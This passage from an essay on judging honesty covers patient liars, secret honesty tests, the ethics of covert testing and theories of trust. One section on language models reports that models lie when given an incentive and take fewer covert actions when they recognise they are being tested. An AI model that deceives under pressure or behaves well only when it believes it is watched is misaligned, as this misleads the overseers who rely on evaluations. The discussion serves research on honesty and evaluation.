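The calculation assumed that Ben's type lies 40 per cent of the time whatever is at stake. A more patient liar would save his lies for when more is at stake, so even a long run of unwatched truths can mislead the manager. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives she doesn't know. She can judge his reliability only by his conduct, because his manner doesn't reveal his motives as it might for Gauthier's translucent people. He becomes credible by regularly supplying accurate and valuable information, which gives even an ill-disposed person a reason to supply it. Sobel's theory also describes when such a person benefits from exploiting his reputation.

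In an invented example, Victor runs the office abroad and earns £8,000 a year more than he could elsewhere. If he lies, he will be found out within months and lose the job, but he will keep what he gained. With ten years left before he retires, the job is worth an extra £80,000 to him, ignoring interest. He won't tell a lie that gains him £500, or even £50,000, but he will tell one that gains him £100,000. In his last year, he will tell one that gains him only £10,000.

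Until then, Victor's record looks like Ada's. Both would give true answers to small questions, watched or unwatched, so those answers don't distinguish them. The manager could rule out that an employee is like Victor only by seeing him tell the truth when a lie would have gained him more than the rest of his career was worth, and few firms can afford to set up that test. The usual advice is to trust a new person with a little at first and then with gradually more. This catches impatient liars while little is at stake, but it also gives a patient liar a reason to wait until he is trusted with more.

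Victor can still be useful to the firm. Sobel sees his theory as justifying long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since the prospect of future business can keep people reliable for years. A supplier who only needs small truths from the office abroad will do as well with Victor as with Ada. The danger comes when the stakes jump or when he can see the end of the relationship, and no one will be able to tell from his record that this has happened.

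### Do secret measures of honesty predict anything?

Everything so far assumes that a lie in a test tells us something about lies elsewhere. The low correlations Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren give some reason to doubt this. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, tested it on adults in Lyon. Recruiters approached passengers getting off trams and buses, picked those without a monthly pass, and invited them to a nearby room for a paid study about transport. They asked the passengers to keep their used tickets, which the researchers would exchange for a free day pass. At the end, 102 of the 244 passengers couldn't produce a valid ticket.

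Each passenger privately rolled a die with three colours, each equally likely to come up. Reporting red earned €5, yellow €3 and blue nothing. Among passengers with a ticket, 46 per cent reported red and 13 per cent blue. Among those without one, 64 per cent reported red and 6 per cent blue. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent of the ticket holders were fully honest in this task, compared with 18 per cent of the others. In a second study, the researchers overpaid students, and whether the students pointed out the mistake was also related to how they had reported their die rolls.

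So the die task predicts conduct outside the laboratory, at least for groups. It is a poor way of judging one person, and nobody should lose a job over the result. The percentages imply that 130 passengers claimed red, of whom 65 had a ticket and 65 didn't. Knowing only that a passenger claimed red therefore raises the estimated chance that he had dodged the fare to 50 per cent, from 42 per cent before the roll. Of the 25 who claimed blue, six had no ticket, which lowers the chance to 24 per cent.

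The passengers also played a game that did let the researchers see afterwards what each person had chosen. For each of seven journeys on an imaginary bus, each passenger decided whether to buy a €1.70 ticket, knowing there would be no inspectors. Passengers without a real ticket travelled free on 45 per cent of the imaginary journeys, and ticket holders on 28 per cent.

Thirty-three passengers had no ticket but said in a questionnaire that they never travelled without one. In the private die task, 64 per cent of them claimed red, the same share as among ticketless passengers who admitted dodging fares. In the bus game, they travelled free only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who admitted it, and not significantly more than ticket holders who also said they always paid. Dai and colleagues conclude that people who care about their image cheat less when the experimenter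 could find out. The group is small, and one or two members may have thrown a ticket away. But if the conclusion is right, the manager has a problem, because image-conscious liars have a reason to pass a test that can identify individual liars.

One way round this is to ask for many private rolls. Forty rolls of an ordinary die add up to 140 on average, and an honest person would reach 175 less than once in a thousand attempts. Someone who reports 180 is almost certainly lying, even though nobody else saw the rolls. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang used repeated rolls with government nurses in India and found that those who reported higher totals were also more likely to be absent from work without good reason. Dai and colleagues mention some limits of that study: nearly all the nurses were women, they earned sweets rather than money, and some had been under fingerprint-style monitoring meant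 to reduce absences, which may have affected how they reported the rolls.

Markus Kröll and Devesh Rustagi went further by studying Indian milk sellers, who can add water to their milk without customers noticing. The sellers reported their rolls of a die that secretly transmitted each result, so the researchers knew who had lied and how often. Sellers who lied more about the die also tended to add more water. This is close to what the manager wants, because it compares the same person's behavior in two situations where that person thinks nobody can check. The method worked only because the sellers didn't know the die was transmitting their rolls.

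### Is it fair to test people in secret?

A secret test of honesty usually involves some dishonesty by the tester. The day pass in Lyon was genuine, but the offer was mainly meant to find out who had paid, and the passengers weren't supposed to realise this. If Ada had worded a letter that way, we would call it a palter. Sungwoo Um holds that people have a right not to be deceived, and that right doesn't obviously lapse when the deceiver is doing research or protecting a firm.

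Psychologists generally allow deception if a study is valuable, couldn't work otherwise, does little harm, and ends with an explanation to the participants. Experimental economists mostly forbid lying to participants, partly because people who expect tricks stop behaving naturally. Staying silent about a purpose is easier to defend than stating a falsehood, so the manager has a better case if the auditor asks questions without the records than if she says the bank has lost them.

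How he uses the result matters more than how he gets it. Researchers in Lyon had no reason to punish anyone, but a firm might dismiss whoever fails. On the earlier figures, someone of Ada's type has an 18 per cent chance of telling at least one lie in ten answers, and someone of Ben's type who recognises the test 80 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance. If the firm tested equal numbers of each, about a third of the people it dismissed would be Ada's type. It would also keep most of Ben's type, the people it wanted to catch, and would now be confident that they were honest.

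Some tests are unfair because they create a temptation that the job never would. Police forces sometimes have an undercover officer hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer on duty records all of it. This seems reasonable, because handling found property is part of police work. But leaving £50,000 in notes on the desk of a bookkeeper who is about to lose her flat would be cruel, and it would show little about whether she dates repair bills honestly.

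One compromise is to warn everyone in advance that tests sometimes happen. Employees can then decide whether to work there, and nobody has lied to them. But the warning may turn the test into a deterrent. Suppose a false date is worth £200 to Ben and dismissal would cost him £10,000. If he thinks that more than one question in fifty is a test, the expected cost of lying is more than £200, so he tells the truth. The firm's accounts improve, but the manager doesn't learn whether Ben would be honest without the threat. To find out, the manager has to keep the tests rare or the penalty light.

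The manager can also learn without staging anything. When missing records turn up, he can compare them with what each bookkeeper said while they were missing. He can look at what people volunteered against their own interest, such as Ada's line about Leo's reconciliations. He can also notice who invites a check, since Ada loses nothing by offering to show her records, while Ben gives up his chance to lie. This sign becomes less reliable once people know about it, because Ben will make the same offer when he sees that holding back looks suspicious.

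### The same problem in language models

Researchers face this problem with language models, the systems behind chatbots, too. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) called a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match its beliefs. They proposed enforcing truthfulness first, because checking honesty requires knowing what a system believes. They also feared that a rule against dishonesty would reward a system for acquiring convenient false beliefs.

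In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated lies from mistakes by asking 30 models neutral questions to establish their beliefs, then giving them a reason to say something else. No model was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, though newer models have since replaced those tested. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The researchers avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" because such names might make a question look like a test.

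A model that recognises a test resembles Ben's type in the last row of the first table. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and found evidence that this awareness helped cause the reduction. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that uses only feedback on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct, because a system that says whatever its evaluators would judge true can earn the same feedback as an honest one.

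### Trusting and relying

If the manager can't be sure what Ben is like, he might ask whether he needs to be sure. The answer depends partly on what trust is, and philosophers disagree about whether someone in Ben's position can deserve trust.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) began much of the modern discussion. Baier points out that we can rely on people we don't trust. Shoppers who no longer trust one another may still count on security guards to scare people out of poisoning the food on the shelves. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which leaves us vulnerable if that goodwill is missing. That is why people feel betrayed when someone abuses their trust, but only disappointed when something they relied on fails. Kant's neighbours, for example, could set their clocks by his daily walk, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in one day.

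Baier also proposes judging whether a relationship of trust is decent by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was counting on. An auditor who relies on Ben's false belief that her folder is full fails this test, because she would lose her hold on him if he looked inside. A manager who relies on secret tests may fail it too, since Ada might be less forthcoming with him if she found out.

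Russell Hardin disagrees about goodwill. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) he argues that I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. He calls this encapsulated interest, since your interests then include mine. He begins with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about an officer in charge of army funds. For years, the officer secretly lends the money to a merchant after each audit, and the merchant returns it with a present before the next audit. When the officer learns he is to be replaced, he asks for the last loan back, and the merchant denies ever receiving any money from him.

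The merchant behaved as Sobel's theory predicts. Hardin can explain both why the officer was right to rely on the merchant for years and why the officer should have stopped. If Hardin is right, the manager needs to keep track of what Ben wants from the firm and how long he will want it, but doesn't need to know whether Ben is honest at heart. A wish to keep the auditor as a client for the next twenty years would be encapsulated interest, because it would give Ben a reason to care how things go for her. Fear of the bank's records isn't quite encapsulated interest, because it gives him no such reason.

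Hardin's account leaves out something people ordinarily expect. If a patient discovered that her surgeon had told her the truth about a failed operation only because he hoped to operate on her again, she might say she could predict him, but probably not that she could trust him.

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill or interest. She argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you plan to eat the leftovers, you are relying on her, but she doesn't betray you by finishing it, because she never committed to feeding you. Hawley developed the idea in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), where being trustworthy largely means avoiding commitments that one won't fulfil.

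Hawley thinks trustworthiness doesn't depend on why a person meets a commitment. Ben has committed to giving the auditor true answers and he gives them, so he seems trustworthy in audits. This fits the way people talk about accountants and couriers, whose motives hardly anyone asks about. But it doesn't make Ben a good choice for the office abroad. If he accepts the job and promises accurate reports, he makes a commitment he won't keep, which Hawley thinks a trustworthy person avoids doing. A man who knew he was like Ben and turned the job down for that reason would be more trustworthy than Ben, and arguably more honest.

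Onora O'Neill is concerned more with placing trust well than with defining it. In her Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), she argues that people need to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, and that this requires evidence they can assess. She therefore objects to the common complaint that society needs more trust. In later work she treats trustworthiness as a combination of honesty, competence and reliability in a particular matter. She thinks many systems of targets and audits make these harder to judge because professionals start working to meet the measure, and she compares constant checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing.

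O'Neill's complaint fits the manager's file of 100 watched truths fairly well. But she doesn't want to abolish checks, and her argument wouldn't justify doing so. She wants checks by people who understand the work well enough to ask about what matters. In Ben's case, that would include his opinion of the slow customer as well as the date on the bill.

### How far constraint can carry the weight

Constrained truthfulness is enough when the constraint covers everything that one relies on. Suppose each bookkeeper answers 1,000 questions a year, at the rates of lying used earlier, and knows which answers somebody will check:

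| Share of answers that someone checks | Lies from Ada's type | Lies from Ben's type |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 95% | 20 | 39 |
| 50% | 20 | 210 |
| None | 20 | 400 |

If the firm checks everything, it has no practical reason to prefer one type to the other. But even when it checks 95 per cent, Ben's type tells about twice as many lies, and all the extra ones are in the 5 per cent it doesn't check.

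Whether the firm should pay for checks depends on how sure it is of the person's honesty. Suppose a lie costs the firm £100 on average. Checking one of Ben's answers cuts the chance of a lie from 40 to 2 per cent, which saves £38, while checking one of Ada's saves nothing. If the manager thinks a candidate is equally likely to be like Ada or like Ben, a check saves £19 on average, and he should pay for one that costs £10. Once he is 99 per cent sure that the candidate is like Ada, a check saves less than 40 pence and he should stop. If his only evidence is a test that someone like Ben would probably have recognised as a test, a check still saves about £17, so he should go on checking however well the candidate did.

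This assumes that the firm can check the answer, finds each lie in time to limit the harm, and imposes a penalty large enough to matter to the person. In medicine, for example, a false report may be discovered too late to treat the patient.

Firms often come to rely on people for more than they can check, and successful checking makes this more likely. An audit finds no lies when the people audited are honest, but also when the audit itself deters them from lying. If a firm drops its audits as a waste of money because they have found no lies in ten years, it is treating the effect of the constraint as evidence about the person. It makes the same mistake when it promotes Ben to the office abroad because his file is spotless.

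The false answers are only part of the loss. Suppose that after Ben has spent a year abroad, the firm discovers one of his lies and realises what type he is. He has given 200 answers that nobody checked. About 80 of them are probably false, but the manager cannot tell which, so he has to throw out the 120 true ones as well or pay to check them all, including those he has already used to set prices and lend money. If he had sent Ada, about four of the 200 would have been false, and if one of them had been discovered, he could reasonably have gone on using the rest.
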